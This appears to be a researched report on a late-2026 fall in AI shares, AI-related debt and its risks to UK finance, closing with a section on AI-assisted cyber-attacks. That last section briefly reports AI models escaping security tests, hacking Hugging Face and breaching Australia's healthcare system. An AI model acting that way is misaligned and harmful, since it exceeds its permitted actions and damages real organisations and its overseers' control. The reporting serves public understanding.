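| Monday 9 November | +2.3% | +2.7% | AMD +13.3%, Micron (memory chips) +6.3%, CoreWeave +5.6%, Nvidia −4.3% |
| Thursday 19 November | −2.0% | −2.3% | AI shares fell again |

The S&P 500 rose on Friday 6 November but still lost 2.7% over the week. On Monday 9 November, the day of Bailey's lecture, it jumped to 7,549.94, slightly higher than on the eve of the election. The Nasdaq was also a little higher than a week earlier. The Associated Press's *US stocks rally and recover most of last week's losses* (2026) attributes the rebound to good company profits and a 5.8% fall in the price of oil, as investors grew more hopeful about the war with Iran.

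Alencar wrote, without giving a source, that Thursday's fall wiped more than £2.4 trillion off the US stock market. The figure is plausible, and pounds seem to be the right currency, because $2.4 trillion would be too small. US shares were worth roughly $70 trillion at the start of 2026, and the S&P 500 had risen by about 12% by the day before the fall. A 4.4% drop would therefore have cost shareholders about $3.4 trillion, or £2.6 trillion if a pound buys $1.33. The market recovered most of the loss within two trading days.

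The rebound didn't last. By 19 November the S&P 500 had fallen six days in a row to 7,175.83, which was 8.2% below its record and lower than at the end of election week. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) attributes that day's fall to worries that the AI boom might be over, even though investors had welcomed Anthropic's first day as a listed company.

Share prices steadied in the last week of November. Choe (2026), in *U.S. stocks rise again to trim their big loss for November*, described a "manic November" with some of the sharpest swings in years. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, closed the month at 50,823.73 (Revell, 2026, *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note*), only 1.8% lower than at the end of October.

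### CoreWeave's bonds

The financing worry began well before the election, and most of it concerned CoreWeave. The company borrows to buy AI chips, puts them in data centres and rents them out. It planned to spend $35–39 billion in 2026, almost three times the top of its sales forecast, according to *CoreWeave债券收益率逼近15%引发AI算力股大跌，融资扩张模式承压* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Its interest payments equalled 24% of its sales in 2025.

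In June CoreWeave sold a bond that pays 9.625% a year and matures in 2032. On 14 October the bond's yield came close to 15%. The yield is the yearly return a new buyer earns if the company pays everything it owes, so it rises when the bond's price falls. At 15%, investors were paying about 80 cents for each dollar CoreWeave had promised to repay.

CoreWeave's shares fell by about 16% that day, and investors also sold shares in Oracle and other companies that provide computing for AI. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 25% over five trading days, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, described the company as something of an early warning sign for AI investments.

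Other deals showed the same strain:

| Date in 2026 | Borrowing | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| June | Applied Digital sells $1.59 billion of bonds to build a data centre for CoreWeave | 7% |
| June | CoreWeave sells its 2032 bond | About 9.6% |
| September | An affiliate of the investment firm Blue Owl sells $1.1 billion of bonds for a CoreWeave data centre in Virginia | 9.25% |
| Mid-October | Investors trade CoreWeave's 2032 bond | About 15% |
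| Early November | Investors trade the same bond | Above 16% |
| Late November | Banks prepare a loan to CoreWeave with Meta's backing | About 7% |

The two data-centre bonds make the best comparison. Applied Digital's 7% was good news at the time, because a similar sale had cost 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). By September investors wanted 9.25% from the Virginia project, about 2.7 percentage points more than bonds with the same credit rating paid. The rating agency S&P Global named the project's dependence on CoreWeave, its only tenant, as a key risk, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

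Even with a tenant as strong as Meta, CleanSpark had to offer lenders big concessions to finance a data centre it was developing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Selling shares became harder too. In the week to 15 October, the data-centre companies AirTrunk and Firmus and the energy developer SB Energy paused or dropped plans to list on the stock market, according to the investment blog post *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off* (Mark, 2026).

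### How expensive loans lower chipmakers' shares

New lenders to CoreWeave will want a return similar to the higher yield on its existing bonds, and CoreWeave needs a lot of new money. If it borrowed $10 billion at 15% instead of 9.625%, it would pay about $540 million more in interest every year. The interest it pays on bonds it has already sold doesn't change.

Suppose a company wants to borrow $1 billion for a data centre that will earn $120 million a year, after running costs and wear. At 7% interest the company makes a profit of $50 million a year. At 12% it makes nothing, and at 15% it loses $30 million. The company would then sensibly wait, even if demand for computing was strong.

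If $600 million of that money was for chips, a chipmaker now has to wait for a $600 million order. The makers of generators and cooling equipment lose business as well. Investors who expect many such delays will pay less for all these companies' shares, and they may sell before anyone has cancelled a project.

The effect on a share's price can be much larger than the effect on this year's sales. In the earlier example, a share that pays £4 next year is worth £100 if investors want an 8% return and expect 4% growth forever. If they lower their growth forecast to 3%, the share is worth £80. A long boom in data-centre building had encouraged investors to expect a lot of growth from chipmakers.

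General interest rates can't explain Thursday's fall, though. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had dropped from a peak above 5.30% in October to 4.86% by 6 November, while CoreWeave's yield went above 16%. Lenders had become more worried about CoreWeave itself, or about its industry.

### The election and the votes on data centres

Most news reports on Thursday blamed the election. Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, wrote that investors were weighing what the Democratic victories meant for the AI boom and data centres. *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) cites Adam Crisafulli of the research firm Vital Knowledge, who pointed to growing "headline" risks around AI, meaning the risk of bad news.

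New federal rules were a fairly distant threat because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027 and President Trump can veto its bills. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need his signature.

Local limits on data centres were more imminent. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) tied the sell-off to these votes. Democrats also won power in several states. States and towns have more say than Congress over where a company can build. A developer that one town turns away can try another, but may lose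 a year or more.

A share price can fall before any new law passes if investors come to think one is more likely. Suppose a chipmaker's share is worth $100 if data-centre building goes ahead freely and $70 if governments restrict it. Investors who see a 10% chance of restrictions will pay $97. If they raise the chance to 40%, they will pay $88, a fall of 9.3%, which matches Nvidia's on Thursday. That is a very large shift in response to results that were only partly a surprise, so politics may explain only part of the fall.

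The timing also raises doubts about the election as the cause. Investors had already reacted to the result on Wednesday, when shares in Trump's media company fell 24.5% and those in the weapons maker Lockheed Martin fell 6.9%. Yet the S&P 500 was down only 0.4% minutes after trading opened on Thursday. By early afternoon it was down 3.9%, more than a day after investors had learned who won. Some may have needed time to study the local results, and others probably sold because prices were falling.

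Ipek Ozkardeskaya of the bank Swissquote combined the two explanations. She thought the Democrats' win could hinder AI investment when people already had doubts about its cost, returns and financing. This is the most convincing account, because political delays and expensive debt make each other worse. A half-finished data centre waiting for a permit earns nothing, but its owner still owes interest. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that CNBC also linked the rise in CoreWeave's yield to new political hurdles.

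### Nvidia and the Federal Reserve

Nvidia fell 4.3% on Monday 9 November after news of an investigation at the company. That news can't have caused Thursday's sell-off, because investors learned of it afterwards. According to EconoTimes, the trading firm IG warned on Monday that pressure on Nvidia could spread to other AI shares. But AMD, Micron and CoreWeave all rose that day.

Daniela Hathorn, an analyst at the trading firm Capital.com, thought that high AI share prices and further interest-rate rises were bigger risks than the investigation. Kiplinger's *Dow Adds 1,104 Points Even as Nvidia Stock Sinks* reports that on Monday traders saw an 84% chance of a rate rise in December. This was partly because of a strong jobs report published on Friday, the day after the big fall. Shares rose on Monday despite those odds. Interest rates may have made investors nervous in general, but the timing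 makes them a poor explanation for Thursday's fall.

High prices help to explain why fears of a delay caused such a large fall, but they don't explain its timing either, since AI shares had been expensive for months.

### Which shares fell

Amazon's shares rose by 7% between the election and Monday 9 November, while Micron, CoreWeave and the memory company Sandisk fell, according to CNBC figures that EconoTimes quoted. If investors had simply lost faith in AI, they would probably have sold Amazon too, because it is one of the biggest builders of AI data centres and owns part of Anthropic.

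Limits on building data centres would produce this pattern. Chipmakers would sell less, whereas Amazon already owns many data centres and could charge more for them if new ones became scarce. CNBC's Jim Cramer similarly argued that slower data-centre growth could favour Amazon. The pattern also fits equipment suppliers such as Caterpillar, whose generators help to power data centres and whose shares lost more than 10% in election week.

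The financing explanation fits Amazon too, because the company can pay for much of its construction with its own cash and can borrow cheaply. Its rise is therefore good evidence against a general loss of faith in AI, but it doesn't show which of the other two explanations is right. Amazon is also mainly a retailer, and retailers benefit from cheaper oil and hopes of lower tariffs.

The share prices of CoreWeave and AMD are more useful for separating the effects of politics from those of financing. CoreWeave was among the companies that fell most during the bond scare of 14 October. On 5 November it fell by 9.8%, while AMD, which has far less debt, fell by 17.3%. Investors that day seem to have worried more about chip orders than about whether companies could repay their loans.

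Over the longer period, CoreWeave did worse than AMD. AMD had made up its election-week loss by Monday evening, helped by an analyst who had just recommended the shares, while CoreWeave was still almost 11% below its price at the end of October. The fear about chip orders faded quickly, at least for AMD, but doubts about CoreWeave remained.

Share prices abroad support the same conclusion. On Thursday, before New York opened, Hong Kong's main index rose by 3.7% and India's by 2.8%, and London's was up by about 1%. Investors were selling in the markets that depend most on AI chips, such as South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, rather than selling shares in general.

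### Whether a bubble was bursting

On the evidence to the end of November, the sell-off was a correction in expensive shares, set off by a change in political odds and made worse by worries about debt. Falls of about 10% are common, and stock markets usually recover from them. On 19 November, after two rounds of selling, the S&P 500 was still up 4.8% since the start of the year.

Lenders hadn't abandoned AI either, though they had become choosier. Late in November, banks were preparing a multibillion-dollar loan to CoreWeave at about 7%, far below what its own bondholders wanted, because Meta was backing the loan (Ehsan, 2026, *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*). If the bubble had fully burst, even well-backed borrowers would probably have struggled.

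But a bubble can look like this when it starts to burst. In March 2000 the Nasdaq fell by 9% in three trading days and had recovered most of the loss nine days later, so there was good evidence at the time that the fall was an ordinary correction. The index then fell by a third in three weeks, and by October 2002 it had lost more than three-quarters of its value.

The sell-off supports Bailey's argument about timing. Investors paid much less for the companies behind AI models once they expected data centres to take longer, even though the models worked as well on Thursday as they had on Tuesday. The sell-off doesn't prove him right, however, and the S&P 500 was higher on the evening of his lecture than before the election.

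It also gives some support to his argument about public trust, which had seemed the most speculative part of the lecture. Public hostility to the industry helped lower its share prices within two days of a vote. However, the voters who opposed data centres were mostly angry about electricity bills, which is a different complaint from distrust of AI itself.

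## Would a fall in AI shares spread to the UK financial system?

A fall in AI shares would make many British savers poorer, but it probably wouldn't cause a financial crisis in Britain on its own. The danger would be much greater if AI companies also failed to repay their debts, because some of their lenders have themselves borrowed. British banks look strong enough to cope with that. Investment funds are a bigger worry, because a fund in trouble might have to sell UK government bonds or stop lending to British companies.

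### Why debt matters more than share prices

The FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market, lost about half its value between the end of 1999 and March 2003. American shareholders lost around $7 trillion in the same slump. The UK economy still grew in each of those years.

The 2008 crisis began with a much smaller loss. Early that year, the IMF estimated that lenders and investors would lose just over $500 billion on American mortgages. UK GDP then fell by about 6%, and the government put £137 billion into failing banks.

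Borrowing explains most of the difference. Someone who buys £100 of shares with their own money and loses £50 is poorer but has no loan to repay. A bank that makes £100 of loans using £4 from its shareholders and £96 of borrowed money is bankrupt after losing £4, and it will usually stop lending well before that. In 2008 lenders couldn't tell which banks held the bad mortgages, so healthy banks had trouble borrowing too.

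The dot-com boom also involved plenty of debt, so the contrast isn't perfect. The telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 owing about $41 billion. The losses fell on a wide range of banks and bondholders, and no large bank failed because of them. British life insurers came closer to trouble. As share prices fell, solvency rules pushed insurers to sell shares, which lowered prices further, until the regulator relaxed the rules.

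In November 2026 the ECB compared the AI boom with the dotcom and subprime bubbles because AI companies have moved so quickly from spending their own cash to borrowing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

### How companies pay for data centres

Cash from their operations is still the largest source of funding for most hyperscalers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Their spending is growing much faster than their profits, so they increasingly need outside funding.

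The simplest way for a company to borrow is to sell bonds directly to investors. The debt appears on its balance sheet, so anyone can see roughly how much it owes.

A hyperscaler can also rent a data centre. A developer borrows to build it, and the hyperscaler signs a lease for perhaps fifteen years. Until the lease begins, the hyperscaler mentions it only in the notes to its accounts and doesn't record it as a debt. But the hyperscaler is still committed to paying, and the developer's lenders are relying on that commitment.

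Some projects put the debt in a separate company, often called a special purpose vehicle. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set one up for a data centre in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the project and Meta owns 20%. The vehicle borrowed about $27 billion, mostly from the bond manager Pimco, and Meta rents the site. Meta can leave after four years, but it has guaranteed to cover part of the loss if the site is then worth too little. Meta would therefore have to pay when data centres had lost value, and its own business would probably be doing badly at the same time.

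Companies with weaker finances often use private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. The funds lend money from pension schemes, insurers and rich individuals, and many also lend money they have borrowed from banks. They charge higher interest than a bank would and publish less about their loans than a company that sells bonds does.

Circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, also affects lenders. A data-centre company can borrow more easily if a large chipmaker has invested in it or promised to support it, but its lenders then depend on the chipmaker too. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports fears of a "Bank of Nvidia" because Nvidia supports so many of its customers.

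### One loan, from the lenders to Nvidia

A loan to CoreWeave, the data-centre company whose bonds worried investors in October, illustrates these connections. In August 2023 CoreWeave arranged to borrow $2.3 billion from a group of funds led by Magnetar and Blackstone. It was still a small private company, and the best collateral it could offer was the chips it was about to buy.

The lenders lent the money to a vehicle that CoreWeave had created for the purpose. The vehicle used it to buy servers containing Nvidia chips, so most of the loan soon became revenue for Nvidia and the firms that assemble its chips into servers. CoreWeave then installed the servers in data centres and rented out their computing power.

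When customers pay, the vehicle's lenders get their interest and repayments first, and CoreWeave gets what is left. If the customers stop paying, the lenders can take the chips. That protects the lenders well if chips are still scarce, but poorly if the customers stopped paying because demand for AI collapsed, which would also reduce the value of the chips.

Nvidia had invested about $100 million in CoreWeave a few months before the loan. In September 2025 it agreed that, until April 2032, it would buy computing power that CoreWeave couldn't sell to other customers. The deal was initially worth $6.3 billion. It makes CoreWeave a safer borrower in a mild downturn, but in a severe one Nvidia would lose chip orders and have to pay for idle chips in the same year.

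A British pension scheme could lose money on a loan like this without owning any AI shares, if it had invested in one of the funds that made the loan.

### What the big totals count

The most quoted totals for AI debt measure different things. In September the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee put AI-related debt issued in 2026 at about $450 billion. *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı* (Oral, 2026) reports that such borrowing had doubled in a year and that, combined with high share prices, it was creating a new area of risk.

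The Bank's November figure is lower because it covers fewer borrowers. Hyperscalers alone should issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of the bonds that financially sound companies sell worldwide. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the total exceeds what the British government borrows through bonds, according to Morningstar.

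The Bank also estimated that hyperscalers' debts and other commitments come to just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and promises of backup funding. In a similar calculation, the US Federal Reserve found about $3 trillion of commitments that seven technology companies don't show as debt, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). The seven also had over $800 billion of ordinary debt, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports. Together these come to about $3.8 trillion, which is close to the Bank's estimate, although the two central banks looked at slightly different companies.

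Bloomberg's count of more than $3 trillion covers future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

| Amount | Who counted it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Bank of England, September 2026 | AI-related debt issued in 2026 so far |
| More than $305 billion | Bank of England, November 2026 | Hyperscalers' bonds only, forecast for the whole of 2026 |
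| More than $680 billion | Federal Reserve, November 2026 | Debt tied to advanced computing, by October 2026 |
| About $3 trillion | Federal Reserve, November 2026 | Seven companies' leases, contracts and guarantees that they don't record as debt |
| More than $3 trillion | Bloomberg, October 2026 | Future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle on data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, plus some unrelated items |
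| Just over $4 trillion | Bank of England, November 2026 | Hyperscalers' debt plus their leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup funding |

Adding these figures together would count the same data centre several times. If a developer borrows $10 billion to build one and Amazon agrees to rent it for $1 billion a year over fifteen years, the loan adds $10 billion to AI debt and the lease adds $15 billion to Amazon's commitments, though Amazon owes only $1 billion of that in any one year. The figures are also not forecasts of losses, because most of the money pays for things the companies expect to use.

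### What the Bank of England found in November

In its November *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Its main concern was that AI debt now links markets that used to be more separate. A single data centre might depend on a bond, a private loan, a lease and a chipmaker's guarantee. If one of these fails, the investors behind the others have to reconsider their commitments.

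When a hyperscaler has guaranteed a financing vehicle's debts, outsiders may not know how much it would have to pay, or when. This secrecy makes the risk worse because lenders who can't tell which borrowers are in trouble may cut lending to all of them, as happened in 2008. The Bank expects AI companies to need even more finance in 2027, including from riskier parts of the debt market.

The fall in AI shares has mostly not spread so far. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week in mid-November. Some hedge funds, investment funds that often borrow to make larger bets, made the price swings bigger by selling investments to reduce their borrowing. But the Bank found little effect on other markets, and the UK financial system kept working normally.

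That is good evidence that the system can survive a quick fall in share prices, but weaker evidence about debt, because prices partly recovered and the biggest borrowers kept paying. The Bank warned that in a worse shock, investors who lost money on shares might also have to sell government bonds.

Lenders already treat strong and weak borrowers very differently. Lower-rated AI companies pay a larger premium over government borrowing rates than they did in the summer. Faisal reports that by late November one of CoreWeave's bonds was trading at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18%. He also reports that Citi and JPMorgan were trying to pass on some of their AI loans to other investors, and that the Spanish bank BBVA was considering a similar deal for about €500 million of data-centre loans.

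### Pension funds and insurers

Workplace pensions give British people their biggest stake in AI shares. Many younger workers have most of their pension in a fund that follows the world's stock markets, and American AI companies make up roughly a quarter of those markets. Someone with £20,000 in such a fund therefore has about £5,000 in AI companies. If those companies' shares fell by 40%, the saver would lose about £2,000, or 10% of their savings, even if every other share kept its value.

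That would be painful for savers, especially those close to retirement, but it wouldn't bankrupt the pension fund. The fund hasn't promised to pay a particular amount, so savers bear the loss.

In older company schemes that promise a fixed pension, the employer has to make up the difference if the investments fall short. These schemes hold over £1 trillion, with less than a fifth in shares and most in bonds, so an AI crash would hurt them more if it disturbed the bond market.

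Insurers that pay people a fixed income in retirement also rely mainly on bonds and long-term loans, and AI companies are now selling debt that suits them. In February 2026 Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in pounds. Insurers and pension schemes buy very long-term debt like this to match the payments they have promised to make far into the future.

Such a bond can lose value without the borrower missing a payment. A 100-year bond that pays 6% a year would fall by about 14% if investors wanted 7% instead. An insurer that plans to keep the bond can mostly ignore this if it still expects Alphabet to pay. It would have a bigger problem if rating agencies downgraded many AI borrowers at once, because regulators require insurers to hold more capital against riskier debt. Some insurers might sell, and even borrowers with no connection to AI would then find it harder to issue bonds.

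### What households would stop buying

People who feel poorer tend to spend less, but the effect on British GDP would probably be small. Suppose British households own £1 trillion of global shares, including those in their pensions, and AI companies make up a quarter of that. A 40% fall in AI shares would cost them £100 billion. Economists often assume that people cut their yearly spending by a few pence for each pound they lose. At 3p, spending would fall by £3 billion, or about 0.1% of GDP.

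If all shares fell by 40%, as they might in a panic, the same calculation gives £12 billion, or about 0.4% of GDP. This may still be too high for Britain, because most people can't take money out of their pensions before the age of 55 and may not know what they are worth. American households own more shares directly, and if they cut their spending sharply, British exporters could lose more business than British shops.

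### Banks that lend to funds

British banks can lose money on AI even without lending to AI companies, because they lend to private credit funds, hedge funds, and the developers and energy companies that build for the industry.

The clearest figures come from the Federal Reserve, which found that the largest US banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to AI, counting large technology firms, data-centre developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit and utility companies. The banks would lose that much only if every borrower failed and repaid nothing. Much of the exposure is to companies such as Microsoft, which will probably repay, so the likely losses are far smaller.

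A bank that lends to a private credit fund has some protection because the fund's investors lose money first. If a fund with £600 million from investors and £400 million from a bank loses 30% of the total, its investors lose £300 million, half their money, and the bank still gets all its money back.

The fund's other borrowers might still suffer. If the fund lost money on a data centre in Texas, for example, the bank could ask for its money back early and investors might refuse to put in more. The fund might then refuse to renew its loan to a chain of care homes in Yorkshire, which would have to find another lender at a bad time through no fault of its own.

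British companies have become more dependent on this kind of funding. The Bank of England has estimated that companies owned by private equity funds, which often borrow from private credit funds, account for around 15% of UK corporate debt and 10% of private-sector jobs. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that this is one reason the Bank is running a separate exercise on how private markets would behave in a crisis.

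Banks reduce their own risk when they pass AI loans to other investors, which is mostly good for financial stability. But it helps much less if the buyer borrowed from another bank to buy the loans. The ECB devoted part of its November review to how far banks depend on the investors who take over their risks.

A year earlier, Bank of England staff thought a fall in AI asset prices wouldn't necessarily have severe consequences, but that debt, especially hidden debt, could make the consequences worse, according to MLex's *More debt financing for AI infrastructure could test financial stability, BOE warns* (2025). AI companies have borrowed far more since then.

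### Gilts and the cost of borrowing

The most serious way a fall in AI shares could spread to the UK may be through gilts, the bonds the UK government sells to borrow money. Gilts are normally a safe place to put money in a crisis, so if AI shares crashed, many investors would buy gilts, which would raise their price and lower their yield. Mortgages and business loans would then tend to get cheaper.

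Hedge funds have bought a lot of gilts with borrowed money. A fund might buy £100 million of gilts with £2 million of its own money and £98 million borrowed from a bank through repo, a loan secured on the gilts. If the gilts fall by 1%, the fund loses half its own money, and the bank may ask for more security. A fund that has also lost money on AI shares might have to sell gilts to raise cash.

Hedge funds had borrowed nearly £100 billion in this way by November 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Such borrowing has fallen a little since July 2026, but the Bank of England says hedge funds' debts are still high compared with the past. Many of the funds hold similar positions in several countries, so they could all try to sell in the same week. Traders have told the Bank that French government bond yields rose this autumn partly because hedge funds cut their borrowing, but gilts were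 little affected.

Britain has seen this kind of selling before, in two episodes that did not begin with a British bank in trouble. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors sold even safe government bonds to get cash. Ten-year gilt yields rose by more than half a percentage point in nine days before the Bank promised to buy £200 billion of bonds. In autumn 2022, pension schemes that had borrowed against gilts had to sell them as prices fell, which pushed prices down further and forced more sales. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts to stop this.

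Higher yields would quickly affect ordinary borrowers because banks use market interest rates to price fixed-rate mortgages. About 6.5 million households already face a possible rise in their mortgage payments over the next three years, typically of £100 a month, according to *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong financial news site Now Finance. About a million of these households last fixed their rate before interest rates began to climb, and their payments will typically rise by about £200 a month over the next year.

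The Bank thinks the AI boom may be pushing up interest rates around the world, because so many companies want money for data centres. A slump in AI investment could raise borrowing costs for a few weeks while funds were selling, but it would also remove that pressure, so borrowing costs could then be lower for years. British companies with weak finances might not benefit, because lenders who had just lost money on AI would probably charge all risky borrowers more.

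### What the latest stress test covered

A stress test estimates how banks or markets would fare in a severe but plausible crisis. The Bank of England published its latest results for the major banks in December 2025. It tested seven lenders, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest.

In the imagined crisis, UK GDP fell by 5%, unemployment rose to 8.5% and house prices fell by 28%. Inflation reached 10%, and the Bank raised interest rates to 8%. The banks' main capital ratio, which compares their shareholders' money with their loans and other assets, adjusted for risk, fell from 14.5% to a low of 11%. Every bank passed the test, and none had to raise more capital.

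The test scenario looks only a little like an AI crash. It began with a supply shock, such as a rise in energy prices caused by a war. If AI shares crashed, companies would spend less, and inflation and interest rates would be more likely to fall. Most of the banks' losses in a test like this come from people and firms in Britain who can't repay their loans, whereas in an AI crash more of the losses would start abroad, in funds and complex financial deals.

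The result is still reassuring. A 5% fall in GDP is nearly as bad as the 2008–09 recession and much worse than the loss of spending in the household example above. A bank that can survive millions of customers struggling with their mortgages should be able to survive losses on loans to data centres, unless it has lent far more than anyone realises. The test covered only banks, so it doesn't show whether hedge funds would dump gilts or private credit funds would stop lending.

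The worst case for Britain would be an AI crash while households were struggling with the sort of shock that the test assumed. That could happen, because energy prices are already high and Bank Rate has risen to 4%. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports the Financial Policy Committee's November warning that several weaknesses could turn into losses "simultaneously".

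### Why the damage might stay small

British banks are in good health. They have plenty of cash, and few of their borrowers are failing to repay. They lent 9% more to households and businesses in the third quarter than a year earlier, while still paying dividends and buying back shares. Relative to the risks they take, they have about three times as much capital as before the 2008 crisis, though the Bank plans to let them hold slightly less. British households and companies as a whole don't have especially large debts either.

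Britain has few large AI companies, so most of the first losses would fall on American investors. This gives the UK only limited protection, because London is a centre for international lending and its banks do business with global funds that hold AI shares.

The biggest borrowers are also unusually profitable. At 5%, interest on $305 billion of new hyperscaler bonds would cost about $15 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together made about $370 billion of profit in 2025. These four seem very unlikely to default on their bonds soon, even if AI proved disappointing.

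The Next Web reports that building programmes have pushed free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta below zero, so both have less spare cash than before. But either company could reverse this by building less.

If hyperscalers such as Meta and Microsoft stopped renting extra computing power, that would protect their own lenders, but suppliers like CoreWeave would lose their best customers and might be unable to repay their debts. A lender's safety therefore depends heavily on whether it has a claim on a hyperscaler or only on one of its suppliers.

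Even then, the sums are smaller than in 2008. If lenders lost 30% of the $680 billion that the Federal Reserve counted, they would lose about $200 billion, less than half of the IMF's early estimate of losses on American mortgages. Britain could probably manage losses of that size if they were spread over banks, insurers and funds in many countries, but it would be much harder if most of them fell on a few funds that had borrowed against gilts.

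## Are AI-assisted cyber-attacks a threat to financial stability?

AI has made a serious cyber-attack on the financial system more likely, but no AI-assisted attack has yet come close to causing a financial crisis. The best models can now break into computer systems in tests without human help, and in 2026 some got into real systems when tests went wrong. Banks can use similar models to find weaknesses before criminals do and repair them. But hurried repairs to software can cause outages.

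### How one firm's trouble spreads

Most cyber-attacks on financial firms hurt only the firm and its customers. They threaten financial stability when other firms can't do business either.

Missed payments can spread the disruption from a cyber-attack within hours. If an attack shuts down a bank's systems on an afternoon when it owes another bank £2 billion, the second bank may have to borrow the money or make its own payments late. By the next day, companies with no connection to the attack may be short of cash for wages.

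Shared suppliers can make many firms fail at once. If ten banks run separate systems and each system fails one day in a thousand, they will almost never all fail together. If all ten rent computing from one cloud company that fails one day in a thousand, they all stop on that day. Renting may still be a sensible choice for each bank, because a large cloud company is probably better at security than a small bank.

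Corrupted data is harder to deal with than missing data. A bank that loses its records can restore a recent copy. If an intruder has altered some records, the bank has to work out when the changes began and which copies are still correct, and it may have to stop taking payments while it does so.

An attack can also damage confidence. People who couldn't see their balance for three days may move their money as soon as the app works again, and customers of other banks may wonder whether theirs is next. A bank with sound finances could then run short of cash.

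Several of these effects followed an attack in November 2023 on ICBC Financial Services, the New York broker of China's largest bank. Criminals locked some of its computers to extort money. The broker could no longer settle trades in US government bonds normally, and staff sent trade details across Manhattan on a USB stick. For a time the broker owed BNY Mellon, the bank that settles such trades, about $9 billion, many times the broker's capital. The broker's parent had to put in money, and BNY Mellon cut its electronic link to the broker until it was confident it was safe to reconnect.

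The bond market kept working, partly because the broker was fairly small and its parent could pay. A similar attack on a larger firm, or on several firms at once, would have been much harder to contain. There is no sign that the criminals needed AI.

British firms were already worried about cyber-attacks before the AI advances of 2026. The Independent's *Cyber attacks among biggest risks to financial stability, Bank chief warns* (2025) reports that a record number of firms in a Bank of England survey named them among the biggest risks to the financial system. Attacks that year on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and the retailer Marks & Spencer had shown how costly they could be.

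### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The company gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first.

Finding a flaw in software is different from exploiting it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On that trend, AI would have reached the same level around November 2026, so Mythos mainly gave banks less time to prepare.

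Anthropic's figures for finding software flaws are impressive, but they don't settle whether AI-assisted cyber-attacks threaten financial stability. Bailey's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), written on 9 July to the MP who chairs the Treasury Committee, cites the company's claim that Mythos had identified 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. A candidate may turn out to be harmless, and the total doesn't show how many of the flaws older tools would have found.

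OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon followed Mythos, and Bailey wrote that it had also shown a step change in hacking ability. In *Agents of change*, a speech that described the wider trend, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said, "We were surprised this Spring." She said the length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. The earlier rate would a little more than triple the length in a year, while the later rate would increase it eightfold.

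Bailey's letter also gives reasons for calm. Success in a simulated network doesn't prove that a model can break into a well-defended real one. The models still struggled to work reliably and to stay unnoticed for long, they could be costly to run at scale, and their makers restricted access to the most powerful versions. Bailey warned that these limits might not last.

Some of them looked weaker within weeks. At the end of August, The National (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had gone rogue during a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused testing of its newest model in September after the model breached Australia's public healthcare system and tried to break into several US federal departments. Both incidents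 involved real organisations, so they are better evidence of danger than simulations, but they don't show that a model could get into a major bank, stay hidden and stop its payments.

Access has widened too. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Bailey wrote that such safeguards are not always reliable and are far weaker on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated that these models trailed the leading models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

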